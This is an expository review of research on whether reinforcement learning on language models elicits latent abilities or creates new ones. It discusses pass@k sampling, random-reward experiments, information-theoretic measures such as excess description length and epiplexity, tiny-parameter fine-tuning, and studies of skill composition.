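In *demonstration-covered elicitation*, the base model already produces the behaviour often, and training makes it consistent. Much training in format and style fits this case. In *tail reweighting*, the behaviour is rare but appears under repeated sampling, and rewarding it makes it common. In *barrier-crossing discovery*, success depends on retaining a series of unlikely intermediate steps, so plain sampling rarely succeeds. The way candidate answers are generated has to change, for example through a search program that saves promising partial solutions, rewards for intermediate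 steps, or a tool that brings in outside information. In the *unsupported* case, neither the examples nor the samples contain the behaviour, and training needs new data or a different model.

Li and Liu count steadying and tail reweighting as elicitation. They accept that reinforcement learning can help create capabilities, but they attribute those capabilities to the search, tools or feedback used with it.

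Whether a base model seems able to produce an answer depends on how many tries it gets. A language model gives every text some probability, so no answer is strictly impossible, and failure after many tries may only mean that the answer is very unlikely. *The Invisible Leash* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) reports that a base model answered hard graph-colouring puzzles correctly 12% of the time, while its trained version did so 96% of the time. With 2,048 tries per puzzle, both models solved every one. Training would therefore seem to have added a large new capability if each model were allowed one try, but none if each were allowed 2,048.

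The objection can often be answered, because the reason for asking the question determines how many samples to allow. A developer who wants to know whether reinforcement learning could get started should count the samples that a training run would draw. Someone who wants to misuse a model already benefits from 2,048 tries if they can check its answers automatically, but otherwise has to rely on the first.

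### Right answers from wrong reasoning

Pass@k has another weakness in mathematics, where scoring usually depends only on the final answer. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. A program that picked such numbers at random would have about a 64% chance of getting any given problem right at least once in 1,024 tries. Some of the base models' successes at large k could therefore be luck.

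*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) therefore proposed a stricter score, CoT-Pass@K, which counts a try only if both the answer and the written reasoning are correct. The study compared Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, a version trained by RLVR, and used a smaller reasoning model to judge each solution several times. On ordinary pass@k, the base model caught up, as Yue and colleagues had found. On the stricter score, the trained model stayed clearly ahead on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 up to 1,024 tries. The 2025 result matters more because that exam came out after the base model's training data ended.

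The trained model did not lead on every benchmark. On two easier ones the base model soon found sound solutions too, and on Minerva the trained model showed no improvement. The judge can also make mistakes. Wrongly passing bad reasoning probably helps the base model, which gets more answers right by luck, while wrongly rejecting sound but untidy working probably hurts the base model more than the trained one.

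To check for lucky guesses, Yue and colleagues read some solutions by hand. They could judge solutions to six of the hardest AIME 2024 problems that their 7B base model solved, and five of the six had at least one sound solution. They also stress that a program rarely passes a full set of tests by luck, and their curves crossed on programming too. So guessing inflates the base models' scores on some exams, but it can't explain the whole pattern.

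Wen and colleagues also prove that rewarding only answers can improve reasoning. Suppose half of a model's attempts use sound reasoning, and that sound attempts reach the right answer 90% of the time and unsound ones 10%. In a large group, the average advantage is then +0.8 for sound attempts and −0.8 for unsound ones, so GRPO favours sound reasoning even though it rewards only the answers. The proof assumes that the group contains both right and wrong answers. It shows which of the model's existing lines of reasoning will become more common, but not whether training can produce one that the model never samples.

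### Longer training

Yue and colleagues stopped their runs at 450 steps or earlier. The Nvidia researchers behind ProRL suspected that such experiments were too short and too narrow, and that longer training on more varied tasks would extend what a model can do. *Scaling Up RL* describes how they trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model, distilled from DeepSeek-R1, for about 16,000 GPU-hours on 136,000 problems in mathematics, programming, science, logic puzzles and instruction following. They updated the penalty's reference model whenever progress stalled, whereas DeepSeek had updated its own on a fixed schedule. Accuracy on one try rose by 14.7 points in mathematics and 54.8 points on logic puzzles.

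Wu and colleagues, several of whom had worked on ProRL, then checked what had happened to the model's reach. They gave the models before and after training the same number of tries, up to 8,192 in mathematics and usually 2,048 elsewhere, and compared them problem by problem:

| Trained model | Solved before and after | Gained | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL 1.5B, version 2 | 2,388 | 48 | 175 |
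| AceReason-Nemotron 7B | 2,715 | 28 | 56 |
| Skywork-OR1 7B | 2,685 | 26 | 86 |
| Nemotron 14B | 2,418 | 8 | 23 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus 14B | 2,474 | 16 | 23 |

Some of the gains and losses are due to chance. If a model solves a problem once in $n$ tries on average, it will fail every try in about 37% of tests with $n$ tries, so even the same model tested twice would seem to gain some problems and lose others. But chance alone should produce about as many gains as losses, and there are more losses than gains in every row.

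Some of the losses in mathematics may be problems that the base model had solved only by lucky guesses. With 8,192 tries, the random guesser from the previous section would solve practically every AIME problem. Wu and colleagues found that ProRL training made the model's final answers much less varied, which gives it fewer chances to hit the right number by accident. But there were also losses in programming, where guessing doesn't help. On one version of LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, the first ProRL model gained 10 problems and lost 21.

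The gains are few, but some look solid. On three kinds of puzzle, including colouring graphs with 20 vertices, the trained model stayed ahead of the base model up to the largest number of tries. Wu and colleagues suggest that training made the model better at combining operations it could already do separately. They also suggest that it may simply have learned the answer format. The base model often wrote fractions or lists in a form that the checker rejected, so Wu and colleagues had to clarify the prompts and repair such answers to make the comparison fair.

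The same study compared SFT with DAPO, a variant of GRPO, using the same base model and dataset. On Minerva, DAPO scored 41% and SFT 36% with one try per problem, but with 256 tries SFT scored 67% and DAPO 55%. SFT did not reduce the number of problems solved within 256 tries on any of six benchmarks, while DAPO reduced it on four. Further training on mathematics therefore need not reduce the number of problems a model can solve when given many tries.

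The largest gap in this evidence is the lack of results for larger models. The biggest models in these pass@k comparisons have 32 billion parameters, and the 2026 experiments by Cai and colleagues used models of 7 or 8 billion. Wu and colleagues measured smaller net losses at 14 billion parameters than at 1.5 billion, but the training methods also differed, so size may explain little of the difference.

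### Rewards that carry no information

If training improves a model even when the rewards are random, the rewards can't have taught it how to solve the problems. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a survey of research on faulty rewards, describes the best-known case. Random rewards raised the score of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, by 21.4 points, while correct rewards raised it by 29.1. Llama and OLMo models gained little or got worse, and the gains mostly vanished on AIME 2025.

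Researchers have offered three explanations for why models improve under random rewards. The first is that GRPO's limit on the size of each update favours the model's existing habits, in this case solving problems in the style of computer code. The second is that the model had already seen the test. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete 54.6% of them from memory, against 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) builds on this by proposing that random rewards switch the model from reasoning to retrieving stored answers. The third is that strong models from any family improve under random rewards, and that the limit has too little effect to matter. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) studied random rewards using training problems that its authors believe Qwen had not seen, and argues that limiting the updates mainly changes how varied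 the model's answers are. However, Qwen could still have memorised the test problems even if the training problems were new to it.

Mao and colleagues trained an OLMo-2 model with random rewards on prompts in which random tokens replaced the question. When the prompt kept the usual instruction to solve a mathematics problem and show the reasoning, accuracy on real problems rose from 20.5% to as much as 68.5%. The result was very different when the prompt contained only random tokens. Neither the questions nor the rewards contained any mathematics, so the ability to solve the real problems must have come from earlier training. They saw the same pattern in Qwen and Llama models, which makes it harder to attribute the effect to one model family having seen the test questions during training.

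The random-reward results are some of the best evidence for elicitation, but only for the gains that random rewards can reproduce. They don't explain the further 7.7 points that correct rewards added on MATH-500. They also mean that a rise in a benchmark score after RLVR is poor evidence of creation unless someone has also run the training with useless rewards.

### Matching reinforcement learning without training

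Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, changed only how they sampled answers from the base model, not its weights. They aimed to sample each complete answer with a probability proportional to $p_0(y|x)^\alpha$, where $\alpha$ is greater than 1. This shifts probability toward answers the base model was already more likely to give.

Lowering the sampling temperature differs from sharpening the distribution over complete answers because it sharpens one token at a time, as *Reasoning with Sampling: Cutting at Decision Points* (2026) explains. Suppose an answer can open in two ways. Opening A has probability 0.6 and leads to six equally likely continuations, so each complete answer has probability 0.1. Opening B has probability 0.4 and leads to only one continuation. With $\alpha = 4$, sharpening the first token alone picks A about 84% of the time. Sharpening complete answers gives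 A a total weight of $6 \times 0.1^4$ and B a weight of $0.4^4$, so it picks B about 98% of the time. Sharpening complete answers therefore favours openings that lead to a few high-probability answers.

Nobody can compute these probabilities exactly, because that would mean summing over all possible texts. Karan and Du instead start with an ordinary answer, repeatedly rewrite part of it, and accept or reject each rewrite based on its probability under the base model. They report that accuracy on one try matches and sometimes beats that of a leading reinforcement learning method, without training, a checker or outside information. *Power-SMC* (2026) later reached comparable accuracy 7 to 40 times faster.

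Where the method matches reinforcement learning, the base model's own probabilities were enough to find the answers. But it does not always match. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) tested the method with Qwen3-4B-Base on AIME problems. On the 2025 exam, the method scored 13.75%, compared with 13.33% for taking the most probable token each time. On 90 problems from the previous three years, it scored 10.00%, compared with 11.11%. The method also raised the share of responses with no final answer from 12.2% to 22.4% and nearly doubled the share that ended in repetition.

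Raising probabilities to a power would be expected to work poorly on hard problems, because it never changes the order in which the base model ranks complete answers. If a wrong answer has probability 0.5 and the right one 0.000001, the wrong answer is 500,000 times as likely as the right one, and setting $\alpha = 4$ makes it about $6 \times 10^{22}$ times as likely. Training with a reward can reverse the order if it samples the right answer at least once.

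## How much information training had to add

Repeated sampling shows how often a base model already succeeds. Another criterion is how much information training had to add. The reasoning is that if a few bits are enough to unlock a skill, most of the skill was already there. The model that stopped after reversing a string only needed a signal to continue, whereas a model that lacks the secret table of letter shifts needs about 120 bits of information.

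### Measuring bits from the loss

If a model gives the right answer a probability of $p$, its loss on that answer is $-\log_2 p$ bits. A model that guesses evenly among four options has a loss of 2 bits. One that gives the right answer a probability of 93% has a loss of about 0.1 bits.

Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, use these losses to measure what a model absorbs during SFT. They record the loss $\ell_i$ on each training example just before the model trains on it for the first time. They then subtract $L_{\text{test}}$, the finished model's average loss on fresh examples, and add up the differences:

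$$\text{EDL}=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(\ell_i-L_{\text{test}}\right)$$

Suppose a developer trains a model on 100 four-choice questions, and its loss falls from 2 bits to 0.1. If the loss drops to 0.1 after a single example, that example contributes 1.9 bits and the other 99 contribute nothing, so the excess description length (EDL) is about 2 bits. If the loss falls steadily over all 100 examples, it averages 1.05 bits, 0.95 above the final value, so the EDL is about 95 bits. The scores before and after training are the same in both cases.

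Donoway and colleagues explain the formula with a story about sending messages. Alice has the questions and answers, Bob has only the questions, and both have identical copies of the starting model. Alice sends each answer in a code based on the model's current predictions, so an answer to which the model assigns a high probability takes few bits. After each answer, they both train their copies on it in the same way. In an example where the loss falls steadily, she sends 105 bits in total. Sending 100 new answers with the finished model would take only 10 bits. The other 95 bits went into improving the model's predictions.

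If the training answers are picked at random, EDL is about zero. The model may memorise them, but that doesn't help it answer new questions, so the test loss stays at 2 bits. EDL therefore measures only the learning that helps on new examples.

### How the count grows

The total is easier to interpret alongside how it grows with the amount of data. Suppose a model learns the secret table from single-letter questions, with the letters drawn at random. It remembers every shift it has seen and guesses evenly at the rest. The average results are as follows:

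| Examples | EDL in bits | EDL per example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 10 | 8 | 0.8 |
| 50 | 72 | 1.4 |
| 100 | 110 | 1.1 |
| 200 | 122 | 0.6 |

One example helps with only one letter in 26, so it barely improves the model's predictions in general. Later examples fill in more of the table, and the EDL per example rises until most letters have come up. After that, new examples mostly repeat old ones. Donoway and colleagues expect an early rise like this when training creates a capability, which they call teaching. With elicitation, they expect the EDL per example to fall from the start, because the first few examples give the model nearly all the information it needs.

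Learning the answer format can make this pattern harder to see. A model may quickly learn to begin with "The answer is" before it starts to learn the task, so the EDL per example first falls and then rises. Donoway and colleagues recommend scoring only the tokens that contain the answer.

Donoway and colleagues also discuss how one example can rule out many possible rules. Suppose a learner is considering 1,024 equally likely rules, and only one of them predicts "yes" for a certain question. The learner gives "yes" a probability of 1 in 1,024, so a "yes" conveys 10 bits and rules out every other rule. But "yes" is rare, and the usual answer, "no", conveys almost nothing. A label's average information about the rule can't exceed the label's own entropy, which is at most one bit for a yes-or-no answer, so they are mistaken when they say that it can.

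A small EDL doesn't always mean that the model already had an impressive skill. If the right option in all 100 questions were C, a model could learn to pick C within a few examples, and the EDL would again be only a few bits because the task requires so little. EDL can also be small when the model has learned a new skill that few test questions need. For example, a rule that saves one bit on 1% of questions adds only about 0.01 bits per example.

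The result also depends on the training method. A higher learning rate may improve the final model but make its early predictions worse, which changes both parts of the formula. Comparisons are therefore fair only if the method stays the same. The theory covers only SFT so far, so nobody can yet calculate an EDL for an RLVR run to determine whether it created a new skill.

### Changing what the model knew beforehand

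If EDL distinguishes elicitation from creation, giving a model the relevant skill in advance should reduce the number of bits the later training needs. The companion paper, *Bits That Count* (2026), tests this with controlled experiments that vary the model's prior knowledge. In one experiment, summarised by Donoway and colleagues, the researchers first taught models to multiply using the ordinary operator notation and then trained them on a related target task. The prior teaching cut the information needed by a factor of roughly 10 to 100 and changed the pattern from teaching to elicitation.

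This is better evidence than finding that some tasks need fewer bits than others, since those tasks might just be simpler. Here the target task stayed the same while the model's prior knowledge varied. *Bits That Count* reports the same two patterns across several model families and tasks, including arithmetic, reading comprehension and science questions. In many cases of elicitation, a few bits from a single example recovered a large share of the model's best performance. Greenblatt and colleagues had similarly found that one demonstration recovered most of a password-locked model's programming skill.

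Whether so little data is enough depends on the model. *Scale-Dependent Elicitation of Reasoning in LLMs* fine-tuned three sizes of Qwen2.5-Instruct on as few as 29 pieces of reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1. The 32-billion-parameter model recovered substantial reasoning performance, presumably because it could already do more before fine-tuning. The versions with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters improved only slightly or got worse, even though their loss on held-out text improved. Measures based on loss can therefore mislead, since the smaller models got better at predicting R1's text without getting much better at solving problems.

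### Training a handful of numbers

Limiting how many of a model's parameters can change gives a firmer bound on the information training adds. If training can change only thirteen 16-bit parameters, it can store at most 208 bits in them, regardless of how long it runs or how large the dataset is.

*Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (2025) trained only small, randomly chosen sets of a model's parameters. Training 10 to 100 parameters recovered up to half of the performance gap between the pretrained model and a fully fine-tuned one. If those two models scored 20% and 60%, recovering half the gap would mean scoring 40%. Recovering 95% of the gap took thousands to tens of thousands of parameters. An S-shaped logistic curve fitted the relationship between the number of parameters trained and the share of the gap recovered across tasks, model sizes and model families.

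These parameter counts are upper bounds on what the task needed, because a better choice of parameters might have required fewer. Closing nearly all of the gap took around a hundred times as many parameters as closing half of it, so it would be hasty to call a whole improvement "elicited" because its first half needed few parameters.

*Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) went further with reinforcement learning. Its method builds on low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes a model's weight matrices and adds a small trainable correction to each. Even the smallest ordinary LoRA for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model has about 3 million trainable parameters. Morris and colleagues reduced that count by fixing a set of random matrices in advance, training only how much of each to mix in, and using the same few mixing amounts throughout the model.

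They applied the method to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and measured its accuracy on GSM8K's school word problems:

| Trained numbers | Reinforcement learning | SFT |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 76% | 76% |
| 13 | 91% | 83% |
| 120 | 95% | 84% |

The 13 trained numbers take up 26 bytes, or 208 bits. A three-digit answer takes about 10 bits, so the update has room for about 20 of them and can't contain the solutions to the test. In practice it may hold far less. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize* (Tan, Du and Feng, 2026) reports that LoRA adapters trained to memorise random tokens stored 2 to 3.4 bits per trained number. At that rate, 13 numbers would hold about 26 to 44 bits, although the adapters in that study were much larger.

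So nearly everything the improved model used to solve these problems was already in its weights. Morris and colleagues suggest that the model already had the knowledge and only its style had to change, for instance towards longer answers. But the starting model had already been trained to follow instructions, so the experiment can't separate what came from pretraining from what came from earlier post-training.

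The size of the gain also depends on the setup. For another set of experiments, with training on harder mathematics, *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* reports an initial GSM8K score of 88.2% for the same model, a figure taken from earlier work. Training 13 parameters raised the score to 91.8%. Part of the 15-point rise in the first experiment may therefore reflect prompting or answer format. Format is less likely to explain all the gains on harder tests. Accuracy rose from 30% to 54.5% on problems from the 2023 AMC, an American mathematics competition, and average accuracy over six benchmarks rose from 40.3% to 50.1%. Training all 7.6 billion parameters raised that average to 55.2%.

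Llama models responded less than Qwen, barely improving with fewer than five trained parameters and reaching 85% on GSM8K with about 500. Morris and colleagues note that Qwen may have seen similar problems in pretraining. If so, that would help explain why such a small update was enough, and it would support the view that training elicited skills Qwen already had. It would also make Qwen a poor guide to how small an update other models need.

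SFT's weaker results show that the number of bits training must add depends on the training method as well as the skill. Morris and colleagues argue that SFT pushes a model to reproduce everything in the example solutions, including wording irrelevant to getting the answer right. Thirteen numbers are too few to store all of that. Reinforcement learning only has to make successful answers more likely, and the model can keep its own wording.

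### The shortest program that does the task

EDL measures how much information one training method extracted from one dataset. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* instead defines the complexity of a task, given a model, as the length of the shortest program that reaches a chosen score on the task using that model. The model's weights don't count towards the length, and in the experiments neither do standard software libraries. The program might contain a prompt, some compressed training examples or a set of adapter weights.

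This definition gives the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis a precise meaning, which is that many tasks need only a short program once a pretrained model is available, but would need a very long one without it. It also puts earlier arguments from small datasets, small weight updates and clever prompts on one scale, because they all relied on short programs.

Nobody can compute the shortest program, but any program that works gives an upper bound on its length. A program of 4,358 bits, about half a kilobyte, raised Olmo3-32B's GSM8K accuracy to 72.2%. The three pretrained models in the study had started between 2.6% and 29.6%. A program of about 151 kilobytes, the size of an ImageNet photograph, raised Olmo3-32B's accuracy to 78.4%. The larger program was about 280 times as long and added about six percentage points, though shorter programs may exist.

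This explains part of the earlier dispute over the hypothesis. Critics had found that performance keeps improving well beyond a few examples and concluded that fine-tuning isn't superficial. Both sides can be right about the same model, because training can produce the first large gain by adding little information but need to add much more for the last few points. Anyone who claims that a skill was "already there" needs to specify at what level of performance.

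The study also compared models at different stages of training. On GSM8K, the best score from an untrained Olmo3-7B was 1.1%. The pretrained version reached 67.6% with a program of about 5 million bits, or 625 kilobytes. The pretrained version of SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model, reached its best score only with a program of about 6 gigabytes. After post-training, programs longer than about a kilobyte made little difference, and strong performance required less than a kilobyte by the paper's estimate.

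Pretraining made strong performance possible, but sometimes only with a very long program, and post-training made most of that program unnecessary. This fits the idea that post-training brings out what pretraining supplied, but it doesn't show that post-training added only a kilobyte. If a pretrained model needs megabytes or gigabytes to reach a score, post-training may have supplied much of that information. The long programs may also be much longer than necessary, because they are only the shortest ones the researchers found. Both models' post-training had also included GSM8K's training data, which could account for some of the change.

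A program may be short just because the task is easy, and the definition of complexity can't by itself rule this out. Ruling it out would require comparing the shortest program that uses the model with the shortest one that doesn't. The paper defines the difference in length as the information the model contains about the task. The researchers could not measure this difference because it is too hard to find a short program that solves word problems without a pretrained model.

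### One bit per attempt

Pretraining and SFT give a model feedback on every token, whereas RLVR typically gives it one mark for a whole answer. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) describes how people conclude from this that reinforcement learning can add only a tiny amount of information and so can only bring out behaviours the base model already had. Its author finds the success of reinforcement learning puzzling given this argument.

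A reward of 0 or 1 carries at most one bit of information on average, and usually less. Each reward carries 0.81 bits if the model succeeds a quarter of the time, and about 0.01 bits if it succeeds once in a thousand attempts. Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret* (2025) uses the one-bit limit to estimate how much information whole training runs could absorb. The estimate is 320,000 bits for a run with 10,000 problems and 32 attempts at each, and 5.3 million bits for DeepSeek's R1-Zero run.

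But even if each attempt adds little information, many attempts can add a lot. R1-Zero's training could have added at most about 670 kilobytes, more than four times the size of the program that took Olmo3-32B to 78.4% on GSM8K. A 670-kilobyte program could describe a great deal that a model didn't know. Thinking Machines Lab found that rank-1 LoRA, the smallest ordinary kind, matched full fine-tuning in reinforcement learning. This is consistent with reinforcement learning needing to add little information, but a rank-1 adapter for an 8-billion-parameter model still has 3 million trainable numbers, so it could hold much that is new to the model.

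Tan and colleagues tested more directly what reinforcement learning can store. They trained the same adapter on Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct with SFT and with GRPO, using the same 2,000 three-digit additions. Both methods raised the model's accuracy from 77% to about 94%. They measured how much better each trained model predicted the answers it had trained on than comparable new ones. To correct for differences in difficulty, they subtracted the same measure for models trained on other additions. Although the two models were about equally accurate, the SFT model had stored about 193 bits specific to its training examples, and the GRPO model about 57.

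GRPO's 57 bits are consistent with the one-bit limit, which applies to what the reward can convey about answers the model doesn't produce. When the model already produces the right answer often, the rewarded sample contains the whole answer, and training can reinforce all of it.

In a second task, Tan and colleagues hid secret codes among training questions that the model could otherwise answer by reading the prompt. SFT stored 92% of the information in the two-digit codes and 60% of the information in the eight-digit codes. GRPO stored none of the information in either. During GRPO, the model never sampled a correct eight-digit code. For a two-digit code that appeared 64 times in the data, it made 1,536 attempts and produced the code between 0 and 10 times. The code became slightly more probable but remained less probable than if the model had guessed uniformly among all two-digit numbers.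 Tan and colleagues acknowledge that a longer run might have done better.

For facts such as random codes, training that adds few bits teaches the model almost nothing new. The model can't deduce a random code, so it has to be given each one or guess it by luck. A mathematical method or a game strategy is different, because it may follow from things the model already knows.

### Skill that comes from computation

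The rules of Go and chess fit on a few pages. DeepMind's program AlphaZero started with only the rules of each game, without any human games, and became stronger than any person by playing against itself. Each game ended in a win, loss or draw, so its result conveyed at most about 1.6 bits. If training that provides few bits can't teach anything new, then AlphaZero's skill was already present in the rules and the training program.

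In one sense, the rules of the game already contained what AlphaZero learned, since someone with unlimited computing power could work out the best move in any position from the rules alone. Standard information theory leads to the same conclusion, because in it a fixed calculation can't create information. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Entropy to Epiplexity* that it is therefore the wrong tool for measuring what AlphaZero learned. It doesn't distinguish a short description of the training program from the result of running that program for thousands of hours on specialised chips.

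Epiplexity is a proposed measure of information that takes computing limits into account. Data can be described in two parts, a program that predicts the data and the extra bits needed to correct its predictions. Epiplexity is the length of the program that makes the whole description shortest, among programs that run within a fixed time. It measures how much structure a learner with that much computing can find. The rest of the description is random to that learner. A rough estimate of epiplexity is the area between a network's loss curve and its final loss, which has the same form as EDL.

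Finzi and colleagues illustrate this with rows of 64 cells, each either on or off. At every step, a fixed rule sets each cell according to its own state and those of its two neighbours. Three cells have eight possible combinations of states, so eight bits are enough to specify the rule. They trained language models to predict the row after 48 steps from the starting row. The models soon learned to do this under rule 15 and made no progress under rule 30. Under rule 54, they kept improving with more computing and learned a lot of structure.

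An observer with unlimited computing power could reduce all three tasks to the same eight bits. The models had to learn regularities that follow from those bits but take a lot of computation to find. A large bit count from a loss curve may therefore reflect patterns that required too much computation for the model to work out by itself, and doesn't prove that training supplied much outside information. Likewise, a small amount of outside information doesn't prove that the model already had the skill before training.

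The definition of task complexity has the same gap, because it sets no limit on running time. A short program could train a Go player by self-play for months and then use it to play, so Go would count as a simple task even without a pretrained model. The programs in the experiments were prompts, adapters and ordinary fine-tuning runs, so the reported results don't rely on this gap.

AlphaZero's skill took a lot of computing to reach, even if it was latent in the sense that everything needed to produce it was there at the start. Someone who has the rules and the training program but not the computing power can't play well. In Li and Liu's terms, AlphaZero's later play was initially far outside its accessible support on any modest compute budget. Calling its training elicitation would obscure the practical difference between a skill that a short prompt can bring out and one that takes a large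 computing centre.

The size of the final update is better evidence of how much information training had to add than the number of bits in the rewards. Morris and colleagues trained on GSM8K's 7,500 problems three times, with four attempts at each problem, so their run used 90,000 sampled answers to find 13 numbers. Anyone can now add those numbers, which take up 26 bytes, to the same Qwen model and get the higher score without further training. The game rules given to AlphaZero are also short, but having them doesn't remove the need for training. Finzi and colleagues estimate that its trained weights contain megabytes of information.

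## When a combination of old skills is a new skill

Suppose a model can reverse a string and can shift its letters, but never does one after the other. If training gets it to do both in order, the training has added no new fact or operation, but the model now produces answers it did not produce before. Much of the dispute over reinforcement learning concerns cases like this, because long solutions in mathematics and programming consist mostly of short steps, and a base model can often do many of those steps separately.

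An atomic skill is a step that researchers don't divide further. Composition means applying one skill to the output of another. A model shows compositional generalisation when it succeeds on combinations of skills that did not appear in its training, although the individual skills did.

The question is older than language models. In 1988, Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn observed that anyone who understands "John loves Mary" also understands "Mary loves John". They argued that nothing in the neural networks of the day guaranteed this, because a network could learn to handle one sentence without the other. In 2018, Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni built a test called SCAN, in which a network translates commands such as "walk twice" into sequences of actions. They trained networks on "jump" only by itself, and on other verbs alone and in combinations. The networks failed nearly every command that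 combined "jump" with another word, although they were almost perfect when the test commands were chosen at random.

### Longer chains, new pairs and joining itself

People often use the same name for three different abilities. Suppose a model has practised reversing a string and then shifting its letters, and has separately practised doubling every letter and then removing the vowels. If it can then reverse and shift six times in a row, it can extend a familiar chain, which researchers call length generalisation. If it can reverse a string and then remove the vowels, it can combine known skills in a way it has not seen. It may also have learned the general operation of joining skills, which is to use the result of one instruction as the input to the next, whatever the two instructions are. A model that has learned this could apply it to skills from a different task.

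Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, argue that studies of reinforcement learning tend to confuse longer chains with new combinations, since a problem that needs more skills is usually also longer. A model can also fail to combine skills for more than one reason. *Can Language Models Compose Skills In-Context?* (2025), which gave models worked examples in the prompt, found that success depended on the model recognising that a task combined skills and matching each skill to the right step.

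### Small improvements that multiply

Training might extend what a model can do without teaching it anything about joining. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* makes this case with simple arithmetic. If a problem takes $n$ steps, and the model gets each step right with probability $p$ regardless of how the others went, it gets the whole problem right with probability

$$P = p^n$$

If a solution takes five independent steps and the model gets each one right 30% of the time, it gets the whole solution right 0.24% of the time. If training raises each step to 70%, the rate for the whole solution rises to 16.8%. Each step is then a little over twice as reliable, and the whole solution is 69 times as likely. The paper counts a model as lacking a capability below a 2.3% success rate and as having it at 12.5%, because that rate gives one expected success in eight tries. By that standard, the model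 goes from incapable to capable even though training only improved steps it could already do.

"Incapable" is too strong a word for the starting point, though. At a success rate of 0.0024, 128 samples contain at least one right answer about 27% of the time, and 1,024 samples do so about 92% of the time. The argument is much better for longer chains:

| Steps | Samples per expected success at 0.3 per step | At 0.7 per step |
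|---|---|---|
| 5 | about 410 | 6 |
| 10 | about 170,000 | 35 |
| 20 | about 29 billion | about 1,250 |

An ordinary training run would not sample one problem 170,000 times. In Li and Liu's terms, the ten-step problem starts outside the model's accessible support on any normal budget, and improving the model at each step brings the problem inside. The five-step problem was already inside with a budget of a thousand tries.

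The formula also assumes that steps succeed or fail independently. If a model gets all five steps right in 30% of its attempts and all five wrong in the rest, its accuracy on the whole problem is 30%, the same as its accuracy on each step. A model that corrects its own mistakes will also do better than the formula predicts.

The researchers tested the argument with invented systems of calculation that a model could not have memorised. In one of them, a value consists of three letters, like the rotor positions of an Enigma machine. The model combines two values by adding the letters' places in the alphabet, counting A as 0, so that A, C, Z and B, B, C give B, D, B. The other systems involve journeys along a line in a coded notation, knitting instructions in which opposite moves cancel, and turns of a Rubik's cube. The researchers trained Qwen, Llama and Gemma models with GRPO on 12,800 problems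 with one operation each, and tested them on 800 problems with two to five operations.

The original models had failed some of the test problems in all 128 tries. Training raised accuracy on 22.6% of these problems above the 12.5% threshold, to an average of 60%. For a five-step problem, that corresponds to getting each step right about 90% of the time. With more tries, the original models would probably have solved some of these problems too. Accuracy on whole problems also correlated with the product of the single-step accuracies, with correlations between 0.69 and 0.96. Training also made the Llama and Gemma models worse at some single operations that they had previously handled well.

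Multiplication can explain this result only if the models could already carry an answer from one step to the next. They probably could. A row of made-up operations has the same form as 3 + 5 + 9, and pretraining text contains countless sums worked from left to right. A fuller formula would be

$$P = c\,p^n$$

where $c$ is the chance that the model sets out the right steps in the right order. Raising $p$ achieves little if $c$ is close to zero.

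### Learning to nest functions

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, designed an experiment that separates learning the steps from learning to combine them. They wrote 25 functions that change a string and gave them uninformative names such as func_16. One removes adjacent repeated letters, so that *tiheass* becomes *tiheas*. Another appends a string's mirror image. Applying the first and then the second to *tiheass* gives *tiheassaehit*, while the opposite order gives *tiheasaehit*, so the model has to apply the functions in the right order.

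In the first stage, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct learned the functions. Yuan and colleagues showed it each function's code and collected its correct worked answers to problems that used a single function. They then deleted the code from the prompts, so that the model would have to remember what a function such as func_16 does, and fine-tuned it on the remaining text, about 116,000 examples.

In the second stage, the model was given only the functions' names. The researchers divided the functions into two groups, then trained on problems from one group and tested on problems from the other, so no test problem repeated a combination from training. They compared reinforcement learning on single functions, reinforcement learning on pairs such as func_2(func_16(x)), and imitation. For imitation, they repeatedly sampled answers to the pair problems and fine-tuned the model on the correct ones. Reinforcement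 learning used only a grade for the final string, with no worked solutions.

| Second-stage training | Two nested functions | Three nested functions |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning, single functions | under 25% | near zero |
| Reinforcement learning, pairs | 64% | 27–30% |
| Imitation, pairs | 15% | at most 2.6% |

Practice on single functions raised the model's accuracy on them to about 90%. If it had already known how to join functions, it should then have solved about 81% of pairs and 73% of triples. It solved far fewer, so the model lacked $c$, and the multiplication argument can't account for this experiment.

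The models' mistakes support this. Yuan and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro sort the answers to problems with three functions. For the first-stage model, and for the models trained on single functions or by imitation, more than half of the failures came from ignoring the composition, for instance by working out only one function. Most of the other failures came from misreading how the functions fitted together. After reinforcement learning on pairs, the model never ignored the composition, and its most common error was getting an individual function wrong.

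The model trained on pairs also improved on deeper nesting than it had practised, reaching about 15% with four functions and making some gains even with five. Its accuracy still falls faster with depth than multiplying the per-function accuracies would predict. If 64% on pairs reflects 80% per function, accuracy on triples should be 51%. One reason may be that many of the functions lengthen the string, which makes each later step harder.

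On problems with one or two functions, the pass@k gap between the first-stage model and the trained model shrank as the number of tries grew, as Yue and colleagues would expect. But with five functions, it widened from 4 points on one try to about 25 points on 1,024. Yuan and colleagues think earlier studies missed such gains because they trained and tested on problems that the base models could already solve within the allowed number of tries, which left little to learn.

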